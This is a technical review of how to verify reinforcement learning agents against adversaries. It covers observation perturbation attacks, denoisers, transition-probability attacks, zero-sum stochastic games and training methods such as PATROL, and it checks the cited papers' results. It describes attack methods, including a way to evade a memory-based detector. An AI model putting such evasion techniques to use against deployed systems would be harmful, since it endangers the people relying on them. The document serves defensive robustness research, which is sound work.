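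In two rows, FGSM does slightly more harm than the "worst case". This is possible because FGSM may change every feature, while the checker may change only one. For an attacker who can change the whole observation, the worst-case impact is at least 0.87 for collisions and 0.98 for blackouts. The paper's probabilities without an attack, 0.1 and 0.2, are probably misprints, since no attack can raise a probability of 0.2 by 0.98. Values of 0.01 and 0.02 would fit the reported worst cases.

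Extending the exact check to all ten features of the taxi's observation at once would take many more runs of the network. With ε = 2, each feature can take five values, including the true one, so the ten together can take 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations in each state. Methods that bound a network's output over a whole range of inputs can avoid trying each combination.

The table's only proof of robustness is in the fourth row. Both attacks had zero impact there, but only the exact check rules out other attacks on the "done" flag.

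The exact checks took 2 to 65 seconds. For the obstacle, the check took 65 seconds while each attack took over 200, perhaps because the attacks need a gradient in every state. There is little reason to rely on the attacks for models this small. The targeted attack is useful for somewhat larger models because it builds a Markov chain, which needs less memory.

Few other tools calculate the effect of attacks over a whole run. In their survey's table of verification methods, Marzari and colleagues mark none of the methods that follow the victim over many steps as covering robustness. They also report that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, so results like these are hard to compare with those of other methods.

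Gross and colleagues also tried adversarial training, retraining the taxi for 5,000 more episodes under the targeted attack on the "done" flag. That attack had made the taxi drive around forever with a passenger in 19% of runs. Retraining reduced the attack's impact to 0, but attacking any other feature now had an impact of 1. The 0 is only a lower bound on the worst case for the flag, because it comes from the targeted attack. Before retraining, the worst case had been more than twice the targeted attack's impact. The impacts of 1 are the worst case for the other features, because no attack can have a larger impact.

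### Adding a denoiser

Suppose a vehicle passes through state 1 and then state 2. The right action is safe in both. A wrong action causes a crash with probability 0.1 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2. An attacker can make the vehicle choose the wrong action in both states with perturbations within the allowed ε, but FGSM finds such a perturbation only in state 1. A denoiser restores the right action in state 1 under every allowed perturbation but never helps in state 2.

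| Defense | Probability of a crash under FGSM | Worst-case probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Denoiser | 0 | 0.5 |

Without the denoiser, the strongest attack causes a crash in state 1 with probability 0.1. If the vehicle survives, which has probability 0.9, it crashes in state 2 with probability 0.5, so the total crash probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. With the denoiser, only the 0.5 probability of a crash in state 2 remains. The denoiser therefore removes only about a tenth of the worst-case danger, although it would appear to remove all of the danger in a test with FGSM.

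The open-choice construction can include the denoiser, *D*, with one change. In each state, the software runs every allowed observation through the denoiser and then through the policy, and collects the actions

Ω(*s*) = {π(*D*(*o′*)) : *o′* in *B*(*s*)}.

For the vehicle, this set contains only the right action in state 1 and both actions in state 2, so the model checker returns 0.5. The method works because a fixed denoiser and a fixed policy together form a fixed policy, so the result of Zhang and colleagues applies to the combination. It also covers adaptive attacks, since an attacker who knows the denoiser must still choose an observation in *B*(*s*).

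The software has to collect the actions again after a developer adds a denoiser, because the denoiser can move an observation further from the truth. For example, an attacker with ε = 0.6 can't raise the probability of collision above the usual 0.02 for the train that goes only on readings below 0.1, because an occupied track never reads below 0.4. A denoiser that rounds to the nearest whole number turns 0.4 into 0, so the train goes, and the worst-case probability of collision rises to 1. The denoiser changes nothing when there is no attack, so ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the problem.

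The software also has to check every observation the attack allows. If it checks only a sample, it may miss a harmful action, and the result is only a lower bound on the worst case. When perturbations can take any value in a range, the software can't try them all and has to compute bounds on the networks' outputs instead. If the defense has memory, such as a moving average over three observations, the model also has to record the last two altered observations. If the attacker can change one whole-number feature by up to 2, there are up to 25 combinations of those two observations for each sequence of true states.

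No published study appears to have checked a denoiser this way. The 2022 study left the attacker's choice open but included no denoiser, and listed countermeasures as future work. The 2023 study of cooperating teams included denoisers but fixed the attack. Its train benchmark is small enough that a model that leaves the attacker's choices open would easily fit in memory, but its perturbations were not whole numbers, so they would require bounds on the networks.

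The closest published method is in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022). In its simulated driving tasks, one network estimates the positions of other vehicles from an image, and another chooses an action based on the estimate. The method first bounds the estimates that any allowed image could produce, and then the actions that any of those estimates could cause. A tree search follows every such action through a simulator, looking for a path to an unsafe state. The method repeats the search with larger values of ε until it finds such a path, and certifies the last value for which it found none.

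The search is practical because an attacker can change the action in only a few states. Over ten steps, the search visited less than 0.01% of the possible tree. The certificates were meaningful only for some of the agents trained specifically for robustness. The method also requires a deterministic environment, and Wu and colleagues tested it over at most 15 steps. Their first network sits between the attacker and the policy, as a denoiser does, but it estimates a state instead of restoring an observation.

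*CROP* applies a similar tree search to a policy that averages over noisy copies of each observation. It also assumes a deterministic environment, and it computes a lower bound on the total reward.

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) proves that if a policy responds smoothly to its observations, the harm from an attack is limited by the largest distance between the true observation and the denoiser's output. To turn this into a guarantee, a developer would need to know the largest distance over all allowed attacks. Measuring the denoiser's error on a few attacks gives only a lower bound on that distance.

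### Attacks on transition probabilities

An attacker can also change how the environment responds instead of changing the observations. Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems*, study attackers who can change some transition probabilities by up to a fixed budget. The attacker controls either all transitions out of certain states or only certain transitions, and may or may not be able to create transitions that were previously impossible. A policy is robust if no allowed change lowers the probability of the desired outcome by more than a set amount, which plays the same role as τ.

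Letting an attacker add transitions can make a large difference. Suppose an attacker can change every probability in the original single-track chain by up to 0.1. If it can only change existing transitions, it can raise the probability of a collision after the train sets off from 0.02 to 0.12, which makes the overall probability of collision 0.12 too. If it can also add transitions, it can make another train hit the waiting train with probability 0.1 each minute, reducing the probability that the track clears from 0.5 to 0.4. The probability of collision, *x*, then satisfies *x* = 0.1 + 0.5*x* + 0.4 × 0.12, so *x* is about 0.30.

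Oakley and colleagues found the same pattern for a robot crossing a 5×5 grid. Without an attack, the robot had a probability above 95% of reaching the goal within 200 steps. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 who controlled 20% of the states and could add transitions lowered that probability to nearly 0. An attacker who controlled 12% of the states and could not add transitions lowered it only to 85%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of new transitions, because the first attacker also controlled more states.

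They also attacked one state at a time in a 3×3 grid to see which states most needed protection. States next to a hazard or the goal mattered under every threat model. The starting state became important only when the attacker could add transitions.

The search does not prove that the attacks it finds are the "worst case", although the paper calls them that. It repeatedly adjusts the probabilities to lower the chance of success, and can stop at an attack that no small change improves even though a much stronger one exists. A model checker computes the effect of each attack exactly, but the final result is only a lower bound on the possible harm. The search was also slow for such small models, taking almost five minutes on a grid of 225 states with 20 changeable transitions.

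Oakley and colleagues also give a way to prove robustness. They show that, for properties written in PCTL, checking robustness reduces to checking an interval Markov chain, in which each transition probability can lie anywhere within a range. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes Storm's support for interval MDPs, which also include choices of action. To find the highest probability of failure, a model checker can shift as much probability as the ranges allow toward the most dangerous next states, as in the train calculation above. The attacker in Oakley and colleagues' study has to fix its changes in advance, so if the property has a time limit, letting the attacker choose new probabilities at every step gives an upper bound on the harm.

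Designing a policy is also easier when the attacker changes transitions rather than observations. For small models, *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* notes that a version of value iteration converges to the policy that does best under the strongest such attack. The victim still sees the true state, so it avoids the conflict that can leave no single best policy under observation attacks.

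An opponent in the same environment also changes what happens after each of the victim's actions, but those changes can be large. A hostile driver on the single track can raise the probability of a collision from 0.02 to 1 once the train sets off, a change that would require a budget of 0.98.

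## Solving the game between agent and opponent

A hostile driver on the single track can do more harm than an attacker who can change probabilities only slightly, so the model has to include the driver's choices.

Suppose the track is clear, with the victim's train at one end and a hostile train at the other. Each minute, the victim chooses to go or wait, and at the same moment the hostile driver chooses to enter or stay. If both move, they collide. If only the victim moves, it arrives. If only the hostile train moves, it passes the victim and leaves for good, so the victim can cross safely a minute later. If neither moves, they face the same choice again. As before, the victim loses 1 point for each minute it waits and 100 for a collision.

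### The best response to a frozen victim

Suppose training has produced a victim that goes with probability 0.5 each minute. Once the developer freezes this policy, the game becomes an MDP for the hostile driver, as it did for the attackers of the simulated robots. If π is the victim's policy, *a* its action and *b* the opponent's action, the transition probabilities of this MDP are

*P*π(*s′* | *s*, *b*) = Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*).

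A model checker can solve this game with value iteration, as it does for observation attacks. Let *L* be the largest expected loss the hostile driver can cause. If the driver enters now, the victim loses 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5 points on average. If the driver stays, the expected loss is 0.5 × (1 + *L*). *L* is the larger of the two, which is 50.5, so the driver's best response is to enter at once, and no other opponent that the model allows can do more harm.

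The hostile driver knows that the victim goes with probability 0.5, but not what it will do in a particular minute. An attacker who could predict the victim's random numbers would wait until the victim was about to go, then enter and cause a collision every time. The threat model should therefore state whether the attacker can predict these numbers.

### What the opponent sees and what the defense remembers

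This calculation also assumes that the opponent sees the full state. Suppose the victim picks one of two parallel tracks at random and the opponent can block only one. An opponent who sees the choice stops the victim every time, while one who doesn't succeeds half the time.

In a longer game, an opponent with a partial view has to work out how likely each state is from what it has seen so far. These probabilities are its belief, which can take infinitely many values even when the model has only a few states. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) point out in *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* that key problems of this kind are undecidable even for a single agent, meaning no algorithm can solve all of them.

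A developer can avoid this difficulty by letting the opponent in the model see everything. A real opponent with a partial view can't do more harm than this one, which could always ignore the extra information. The result is an upper bound on the harm, as a safety claim requires, but the bound may be loose. For the two parallel tracks, it would be 1 instead of 0.5.

A detector with memory causes a different problem. It can make the model larger, because the model's states have to record what the detector has stored, as they do for a moving average. Suppose the railway installs a detector that counts how many minutes in a row the hostile train has stood still, and holds the victim back once the count reaches three. The count runs from 0 to 3, so adding it to the state makes the model up to four times as large.

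The larger model can also reveal a way around the detector. If the hostile train can creep forward a little every third minute, it resets the count and is never detected. A model without the count could not represent this attack. Keeping the count secret would not help much, because an attacker who knows the rule can count the minutes too. Listing every possible memory is impractical for a detector built from a recurrent neural network, which may carry dozens of continuous numbers from one step to the next.

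### When both sides can choose

To judge whether a worst-case loss of 50.5 is bad, a developer needs to know how well any victim could do. This requires a model in which both sides are free to choose.

A two-player stochastic game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and pair of actions. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. If *J*(π, σ) is the victim's expected return when it uses policy π and the opponent uses σ, the value of the game is

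*v* = max over π of min over σ of *J*(π, σ) = min over σ of max over π of *J*(π, σ).

The victim can guarantee itself a return of *v*, or arbitrarily close to it, and the opponent can likewise hold the victim to *v*. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020) note in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* that the return the victim can guarantee equals the return the opponent can hold it to in all the finite games and objectives they consider.

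In a turn-based game, only one player chooses in each state. Parker uses value iteration to find the highest probability of reaching a goal that the victim can guarantee. The method works much as it does for an MDP, but it keeps the highest average estimate in states where the victim chooses and the lowest in states where the opponent chooses. Both players have optimal strategies that need neither memory nor randomness.

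When the players move at the same time, neither can react to the other's choice, and a predictable player may do badly. In each state, value iteration must solve a small game in which each player chooses once. For the two trains, if *V* is the current estimate of the victim's loss, the losses in this game are as follows.

| | Hostile train enters | Hostile train stays |
|---|---|---|
| Victim goes | 100 | 0 |
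| Victim waits | 1 | 1 + *V* |

If the victim goes with probability *q*, it loses 1 + 99*q* on average when the hostile train enters and (1 − *q*)(1 + *V*) when it stays. Raising *q* increases the first loss and reduces the second, so the best *q* makes them equal. Solving for *q* gives a new estimate of 1 + 99*V*/(100 + *V*). Repeating this from an estimate of 0 gives 1, 1.98 and 2.92, then about 7.6 after ten rounds and 9.99 after forty. The estimates approach 10, where the victim goes with probability 1/11 each minute and the hostile train enters with probability 1/10. For larger games, a linear program does this calculation in each state.

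The timing of the decisions matters a great deal.

| Who knows what | Victim's expected loss if both play perfectly |
|---|---|
| The hostile driver sees the victim's move before deciding | 100 |
| Both decide at once | 10 |
| The victim sees the hostile driver's move before deciding | 1 |

A developer who models simultaneous decisions as turns can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

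### Avoidable and unavoidable losses

The game value separates losses caused by a poor policy from losses any victim would suffer. The table compares four frozen victims in the game where both players decide simultaneously.

| Probability of going each minute | Best response | Worst-case loss | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enter at once | 100 | 90 |
| 0.5 | Enter at once | 50.5 | 40.5 |
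| 1/11 | Enter at once or never enter | 10 | 0 |
| 0.01 | Never enter | 99 | 89 |

The victim that goes half the time could have avoided 40.5 points of its worst-case loss, but no training method can remove the other 10. The railway could reduce that remainder only by changing the game, for example by adding a signal that shows the victim whether the other train is about to enter. That would lower the unavoidable loss to 1. Sounding a horn before the victim sets off would raise the unavoidable loss to 100, because the hostile driver would hear the horn too.

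The victim in the last row is too cautious. An opponent that never enters keeps it waiting 99 minutes on average. Testing it only against opponents that enter at once would miss this, because its average loss would be 1.99, which looks better than the unavoidable loss of 10.

A victim with zero exploitability can still be unsafe. The victim that goes with probability 1/11, for example, collides in 9% of runs against an opponent that enters at once. If only collisions counted, it could make that risk arbitrarily small by going less often, but it could eliminate the risk only by never going.

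A real opponent may be selfish rather than hostile. A guarantee from the zero-sum game still holds, because it covers every opponent, whatever that opponent wants. Predicting what selfish players will do requires their actual payoffs, and an error in one payoff can change the prediction. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three cars at an intersection. A car that yields usually loses 5 points, and one that proceeds without an accident gains 5. In the best Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own), the second car yields and the other two proceed. But if the second car would lose only 4.5 points in a three-car crash, instead of 1,000, it proceeds and the other two yield. A safety argument that relies on the second car yielding would therefore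 fail if that one payoff were wrong.

### Retraining in rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors shows how a defense can beat the known attacker and still make the victim easier to exploit. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Suppose the victim plays rock with probability 0.5 and paper and scissors with probability 0.25 each. The opponent's best response is to always play paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round.

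If a developer retrains the victim against this opponent, the victim will learn to always play scissors, which beats paper but loses to rock.

| Victim | Opponent's gain with rock | With paper | With scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Retrained against paper | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Retraining improved the victim's result against the known attacker from −0.25 to 1 per round but raised its exploitability from 0.25 to 1. The game value is 0, so all of this loss was avoidable.

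A linear program can find the value of the game. If the victim plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, it guarantees a gain of *v* only if *x*₂ − *x*₃ ≥ *v* against rock, *x*₃ − *x*₁ ≥ *v* against paper and *x*₁ − *x*₂ ≥ *v* against scissors. Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≥ 3*v*, so the victim cannot guarantee more than 0, which it achieves by playing each action a third of the time.

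Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2020) also model a repeated version, in which the players continue until one wins a round. Each player can guarantee a 1/2 probability of winning first. Against an opponent that always plays paper, the original victim would win first with probability only 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3, and the retrained victim would never win against one that always plays rock.

Training against a wider range of attackers may not solve the problem. If the victim faces rock, paper and scissors equally often, every policy earns 0 on average, so training doesn't favor the safe mixture over always playing scissors. Methods that train toward equilibrium therefore have to adjust the opponents as the victim changes. KataGo's retrained networks also beat old attackers and lost to new ones, but nobody can compute their exploitability, so the Go experiments can't show whether it rose.

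### Tools and the sizes they can handle

PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, solves both turn-based and simultaneous games. It uses a logic called rPATL, which adds players to the kind of property PCTL can express. For two robots moving on a grid, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2020) give the example

⟨⟨rbt1⟩⟩ Pmax=? [ ¬crash U≤10 goal1 ].

This query computes the highest probability with which robot 1 can guarantee reaching its goal within ten steps without crashing, whatever robot 2 does. To find robot 2's best response to a fixed robot 1 policy, a developer would write that policy into the model as fixed probabilities and let robot 2 minimize the probability of the same event. In 2023, Parker described verifying controllers from multi-agent reinforcement learning as a natural next step, but noted that it would require handling continuous states and closer integration with machine learning.

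Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024), in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, compared several tools on turn-based games, using one processor core, 8 GB of memory and a ten-minute limit. The table gives times in seconds for five of their benchmarks, each in its largest version.

| Benchmark | States | PRISM-games, explicit | PRISM-games, symbolic | Tempest | PET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
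| avoid | 1,436,404 | Timeout | 240.8 | 12.9 | 57.5 |
| hallway_human | 2,025,000 | 50.1 | 4.0 | 101.3 | 39.6 |
| investors | 14,569,251 | Out of memory | 62.8 | 171.2 | Timeout |
| safe_nav | 17,052,941 | Timeout | 110.8 | Timeout | Timeout |
| ManyMec | 75,002 | Timeout | Timeout | 98.6 | Timeout |

An explicit method stores every state separately, while a symbolic one stores them in a compressed form that exploits regularities in the model. PRISM-games used a symbolic method to solve a game with 17 million states in under two minutes. The number of states doesn't reliably predict difficulty, since three of the four methods failed on a game with only 75,002.

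The methods also differ in how accurate their results are guaranteed to be. PET's results are within one millionth of the true value. The results in the other three columns come from plain value iteration, which has no such guarantee because it stops when the estimates barely change. Suppose each minute a collision happens with probability one in ten million, the victim arrives with the same probability, and otherwise nothing changes. The true probability of a collision is 0.5. Starting from 0, value iteration gives 0.0000001 after one round, and a program that stops when estimates change by less than a millionth would report that number, making the victim look much safer than it is. The largest game that any of the guaranteed methods solved in the comparison had about 4 million states.

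Simultaneous games take more work because the software has to solve a small game in every state in every round. Parker adds that it is unclear how to adapt symbolic methods to them. Another weakness is that a model's transition probabilities are often estimates. The most recent advance, *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026), extends PRISM-games to simultaneous games in which each probability can lie anywhere in an interval. The paper treats the uncertainty as a third player, called nature, that picks the worst probabilities for the victim. In a zero-sum game, nature and the opponent both work against the victim, so the software can treat them as one player. The paper also proves that the game's value is the same whether nature chooses before or after the players. The software can therefore find the worst probabilities once for each pair of actions and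 then solve the usual small game.

The extra guarantee adds little time. Solving zero-sum games with probability intervals took at most about twice as long as with exact probabilities. The largest game, a model of a network protocol with over 2 million states, took 71 minutes, slightly less than with exact probabilities. The players in that model almost never have more than one action to choose from. Another network model, with only 104,897 states but about two actions per player, took 62 minutes.

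One of the benchmarks pits a radio user against a jammer. In the larger version, the user can guarantee getting enough messages through with probability 0.77 when the model uses exact probabilities, but only 0.71 when it uses the intervals. A defender who relied on the exact model would have overstated the guarantee by 0.06.

Some of the other published results are puzzling. In the smallest robot benchmark, the robot minimizes its expected cost, so uncertainty that works against it should raise that cost, but the reported cost falls from 4.55 to 4.39. The software may have let nature lower every value, even when a lower value helps the robot, so anyone who uses it for costs should check whether nature raises or lowers them.

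### Games with neural perception

In all these games, the players see the state exactly, but a real victim may see it through a neural network that makes mistakes. Yan and colleagues study games in which the victim sees only its perception network's output, while the opponent sees everything, including that output. They look for the best strategy the victim could follow with this network.

Assuming the opponent has full information is cautious and simplifies the calculation. If both players had partial views, each would need beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on. A fully informed opponent can work out the victim's belief from the history of the game.

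The states are continuous, so the software can't list them. But the perception networks consist of units that output either zero or a linear function of their input. Each network divides the possible positions into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and its output is constant within each region. The software uses these regions to compute lower and upper bounds on the game value, which get closer together the longer it runs.

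In one case study, a pursuer tries to catch an evader on a square divided into nine cells. The pursuer uses a neural network to identify its own cell but never sees the evader. It gets 100 points each time both are in the same cell, with a discount factor of 0.7. After 15 minutes, the software had established that the game's value lies between 5.07 and 9.18, and after two hours it had narrowed the range to between 5.28 and 6.63. With two pursuers, the range after two hours was still 14.1 to 39.9.

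Yan and colleagues also trained a less accurate network, which often misidentified the pursuer's cell. They report that the pursuer did considerably worse with this network in simulations, where the evader exploited the errors by moving to a cell the pursuer would not visit. This is plausible, but the published bounds don't measure how much worse, because they use different discount factors, 0.99 for the less accurate network and 0.7 to 0.9 for the better one.

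In the other case study, which is closer to a safety problem, a car approaches a pedestrian who may step into the road at any time. A network trained on real traffic data classifies the pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross, based on the pedestrian's last two positions. The car then chooses whether to speed up, slow down or keep its speed. A crash incurs a 200-point penalty.

After two hours, the software had not established that the car could avoid a crash. With a discount factor of 0.7, the bounds on the value were 620.5 and 666.7. The published scores appear to add 200 points to every step, so 666.7 is the score for never crashing, and the car can guarantee that it loses no more than about 46 points. These bounds do not rule out a crash, because even one that was certain to happen five steps after the start would lower the score by only about 34 points (200 × 0.7⁵).

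In simulations with a crossing pedestrian, the car stopped safely when the network recognized the danger early. Yan and colleagues could not find a strategy that was always safe from a starting point where the network recognized the danger much later. The late recognition may be the reason, but so may the software, which computes only approximate strategies. Solving the same game for a car that is given the pedestrian's exact position would help separate these causes. If that car could not avoid a crash either, a better perception network would not help.

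### Why Go is out of reach

Go is in principle the easiest kind of game to solve, because the players take turns and there are no chance events or hidden information, but its size is the obstacle. Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, while the largest game in the comparison of tools had about 10⁷ states.

Freezing KataGo removes its choices, but the opponent still has too many to check exhaustively. On a full-size board, the opponent has over 300 legal moves on each of its first ten turns, which gives more than 10²⁴ sequences. The software would also have to run KataGo's search in each position to find its reply, and a search of 4,096 visits needs far more computation than a table lookup.

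Because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position, two games with different histories can reach the same arrangement of stones but allow different next moves. As with the detector that counts minutes, an exact model has to include that history in the state, so it needs even more states than there are positions.

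## Training methods with convergence proofs

Nobody can solve Go exactly, but a developer could train a victim with a method that provably approaches a game's solution. Most defenses have no such proof. In 2023, McMahan and colleagues wrote that nearly every defense targets one known attack, so an attacker can design a different one. PATROL and two-timescale training, both from the same year, came with proofs meant to cover every opponent.

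However, a proof that a training method converges doesn't show how exploitable the network is when training stops. In the game with two trains, the best victim goes with probability 1/11 each minute and loses 10 points in the worst case. Suppose a training method provably approaches 1/11, and the developer stops it when the victim goes with probability 0.12. The adversary's best response is to enter at once, and the victim then loses 1 + 99 × 0.12 = 12.88 points on average. The developer can't tell from the convergence proof alone whether the probability has reached 0.12 or is still at 0.5, but can find the worst-case loss by computing a best response to the frozen victim. That result holds whatever method trained the victim.

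### PATROL's equilibrium argument

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, describe what they call the first provable defense against adversarial policies in two-player games. With *J*(π, σ) again standing for the victim's expected return, the policies π\* and σ\* form a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game if, for every π and σ,

*J*(π, σ\*) ≤ *J*(π\*, σ\*) ≤ *J*(π\*, σ).

The right-hand inequality means no opponent can push the victim's return below *J*(π\*, σ\*). The left-hand one means no other victim does better against σ\*, so no victim can guarantee a higher return. A victim at an exact equilibrium therefore has the highest possible worst-case return.

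The win rate in that worst case may still be low. Guo and colleagues say they cannot guarantee any particular win rate, because it depends on the game. In You Shall Not Pass, PATROL's player 1 won only 24% of games against PATROL's player 2. If these two policies were an equilibrium, no training method could give player 1 a higher guaranteed win rate.

PATROL looks for an equilibrium by training *K* pairs of policies, with one policy for each player in a pair. In every round, it trains each policy against the opponent in this population that harms it most, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. At the end, every player 1 policy plays every player 2 policy, and PATROL keeps the strongest one for each player.

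Guo and colleagues chose this approach because retraining a victim and an attacker in turn may never converge. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, each retrained player keeps switching between always heads and always tails forever. Such retraining also failed to converge within ten rounds in You Shall Not Pass, Pong and StarCraft II.

### What PATROL's theorem assumes

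The paper's Theorem 2 says that PATROL's output satisfies

*J*(π, σ\*) − *e* ≤ *J*(π\*, σ\*) ≤ *J*(π\*, σ) + *e*

for every π and σ, where the error *e* shrinks as the number of training episodes grows. It assumes a bounded learning rate and a smooth, differentiable estimate of *J*. It gives no number of rounds after which the result holds.

The proof relies on the gap between the return of the population's strongest player 1 against the current player 2 and the return of the current player 1 against the population's strongest player 2. Once this gap reaches zero, the proof treats the strongest opponents in the population as the strongest possible. This step assumes a "reasonable large" *K*, but the main experiments use *K* = 2.

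A finite population can't support that step, because a guarantee needs an upper bound on the true gap and the population gap is only a lower bound. The population contains only some of the possible policies, so its gap can be smaller than the true gap but never larger. With *K* = 1, the gap is always zero, because the only policy in the population is also the strongest. With *K* = 2, the gap is zero if all four policies always play rock, even though paper would beat them. PPO would quickly find paper in a game this small, but it could miss the equivalent move in a game between robots.

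Guo and colleagues also tested how much *K* matters in You Shall Not Pass. As *K* rose from 1 to 2 to 3, player 1's win rate against a self-play opponent went from 33% to 42% to 44%, and player 2's went from 81% to 86% to 86%. They conclude that two pairs are enough. But each player faced only one fixed opponent, so the results don't show that a population of two contains the strongest opponent of all.

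The proof has another gap. To show that each training step brings a policy closer to the equilibrium, it needs an inequality comparing the current policy with the equilibrium policy, but it derives this from an inequality comparing two successive policies, which may be much closer together. The derivation would be valid if *J* were concave in the victim's policy and convex in the opponent's, because the slope at one policy would then limit how much better a distant policy could be. However, the theorem is supposed to cover games without this property, and the published proof does not establish it for those games.

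The estimate of *J* is also a problem, because the theorem uses the same error *e* for every possible policy, but the training episodes measure returns only for the policies that played in them.

A result this general would be surprising. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 result by Daskalakis and colleagues that finding even a local equilibrium of a general problem of this kind is computationally hard. That doesn't contradict PATROL's theorem, which sets no time limit, but it means convergence could take too long to be useful. Some of these games also have no equilibrium in which each player makes one fixed choice, so a method that outputs fixed choices has no equilibrium to converge to.

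In one of PATROL's test games, one player chooses *x* to make *x*³ − 9*x*² − 2*y*²*x*³ as small as possible, and the other chooses *y* to make it as large as possible, with both numbers between −50 and 50. The paper lists (6, 0) as the equilibrium, where the payoff is −108. This appears to be only a local equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains from a small change, because the minimizing player can switch to *x* = −50 and get −147,500.

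The game as printed has no equilibrium in fixed choices. At an equilibrium, the best value each player can guarantee when choosing first would be the same. Here it is −108 for the minimizing player and −22,500 for the maximizing player, with *y* = 1/√2.

The printed range may be a mistake, since (6, 0) would be a true equilibrium if *x* could not be negative. The paper's table also lists an equilibrium with *x* = −4 for another game, although *x* must lie between 0 and 50 in that game. Guo and colleagues report that PATROL converged to the listed point in all seven of their small games. If the printed range for this game is right, PATROL converged to a local equilibrium, which contradicts the theorem.

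### PATROL-trained victims under attack

The experiments support PATROL more strongly than the proof does. Guo and colleagues compared it with three versions of self-play in four simulated robot games, Pong and StarCraft II. They froze the victims and trained attackers against them using PPO and a method that also rewards the attacker for changing the victim's actions. Attackers won less often against PATROL's victims than against self-play victims, although the difference was small in sumo between four-legged robots, where these attacks rarely work anyway.

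Victim agents trained with PATROL also did better against ordinary opponents. In humanoid sumo, a publicly available player 1 won 14% of games against PATROL's player 2 and 26% against a player 2 trained with standard self-play. Training with PATROL took about 1.7 times as long as self-play, a modest increase given these gains.

The attacks were too weak to confirm the guarantee, which bounds what a best response could do. Guo and colleagues see them as confirming it because, in every game, the attackers won less often than the opponent that had trained alongside the victim. That result is consistent with the theorem, since no attacker could do better than that opponent at an equilibrium. But a best response would have done at least as well as that opponent, so these attackers were not best responses.

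The humanoid sumo results also raise a question about whether PATROL reached an equilibrium. Self-play's player 2 beat PATROL's player 1 in 77% of games, while PATROL's own player 2 beat the same opponent in only 72%. At an exact equilibrium, no other player 2 could do better than PATROL's own, though the five-point difference may be due to chance. The paper also reports a 49% win rate for PATROL's player 1 in the matchup that player 2 wins 72% of the time. These add up to 121%, so at least one number is wrong or counts draws as wins.

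### A slow victim and a fast attacker

Liu and colleagues train a victim and an attacker together but make the attacker learn much faster. This helps because fully retraining the victim can make it more exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, full retraining raised the exploitability of the victim that played rock half the time from 0.25 to 1.

If the victim instead moves only 0.05 of its probability from rock to scissors and the opponent then finds a new best response, the opponent's gain falls to 0.15. Three more steps of the same size, each against the latest best response, reduce it to 0.05, where it stays unless the steps get smaller. Liu and colleagues compared five training methods on this game, and only the one in which the opponent fully adapts after each small step by the victim got close to zero exploitability.

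In the first algorithm, the attacker plays an exact best response to the victim at every step. Computing an exact best response usually takes too much computation, so the second algorithm updates both players with ordinary gradient steps but makes the attacker's much larger. The attacker then stays close to a best response as the victim slowly changes. Both algorithms output a victim policy sampled from those produced during training.

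The attacker may have only partial control of the other agent. At each step, it decides that agent's action with probability *c*, the control share, and otherwise the agent follows its normal policy. Full control is *c* = 1. Let *E*(π) be the largest expected loss such an attacker can cause a victim with policy π. Liu and colleagues call this exploitability, although they don't subtract the value of the game. Their theorem says that after enough iterations *T*,

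(*E*(π₁) + … + *E*(π\_*T*)) / *T* ≤ min over π of *E*(π) + *e*.

Unlike PATROL's theorem, this one gives a convergence rate. With an exact best response, the required number of iterations grows in proportion to 1/*e*², so halving the allowed error *e* takes four times as many. The two-timescale version uses step sizes proportional to *e*⁸ for the victim and *e*⁴ for the attacker. With those step sizes, the proof requires a number of iterations that grows like 1/*e*¹⁰, so halving the error takes about a thousand times as many. The bound is polynomial, as Liu and colleagues say, but it gives little practical assurance about a training run of ordinary length.

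The theorem covers policies stored as tables, with a separate probability for each action in each state. *J* is still neither concave nor convex in such policies, but if a policy is far from the best one against a given opponent, some small change must improve it noticeably, so training can't get stuck on a mediocre policy. General problems lack this property, which is why the hardness result for them doesn't apply here. Neural networks may not have it either, because changing one weight can affect the policy in many states.

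The required number of iterations also depends on how likely each state is to be the starting state. If a game always starts in one state, as Go does, every later state has no chance of being the start, and the bound becomes infinite. A developer could avoid this by starting training games from many states, but the guarantee would then cover the average result over those starts.

The theorem also bounds only an average over training. If the average excess loss is at most 0.01, at most a tenth of the policies can have an excess above 0.1. A developer who samples a policy at random will probably get a good one, but the last policy could still be bad. Liu and colleagues say that a known regularization technique could extend the result to the last policy.

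### How little partial control an attacker needs

Liu and colleagues also bound the harm that an attacker with control share *c* can do to any fixed victim. With rewards between 0 and 1 and discount factor γ, they prove that the attack changes the victim's return by at most

2*c* / (1 − γ)².

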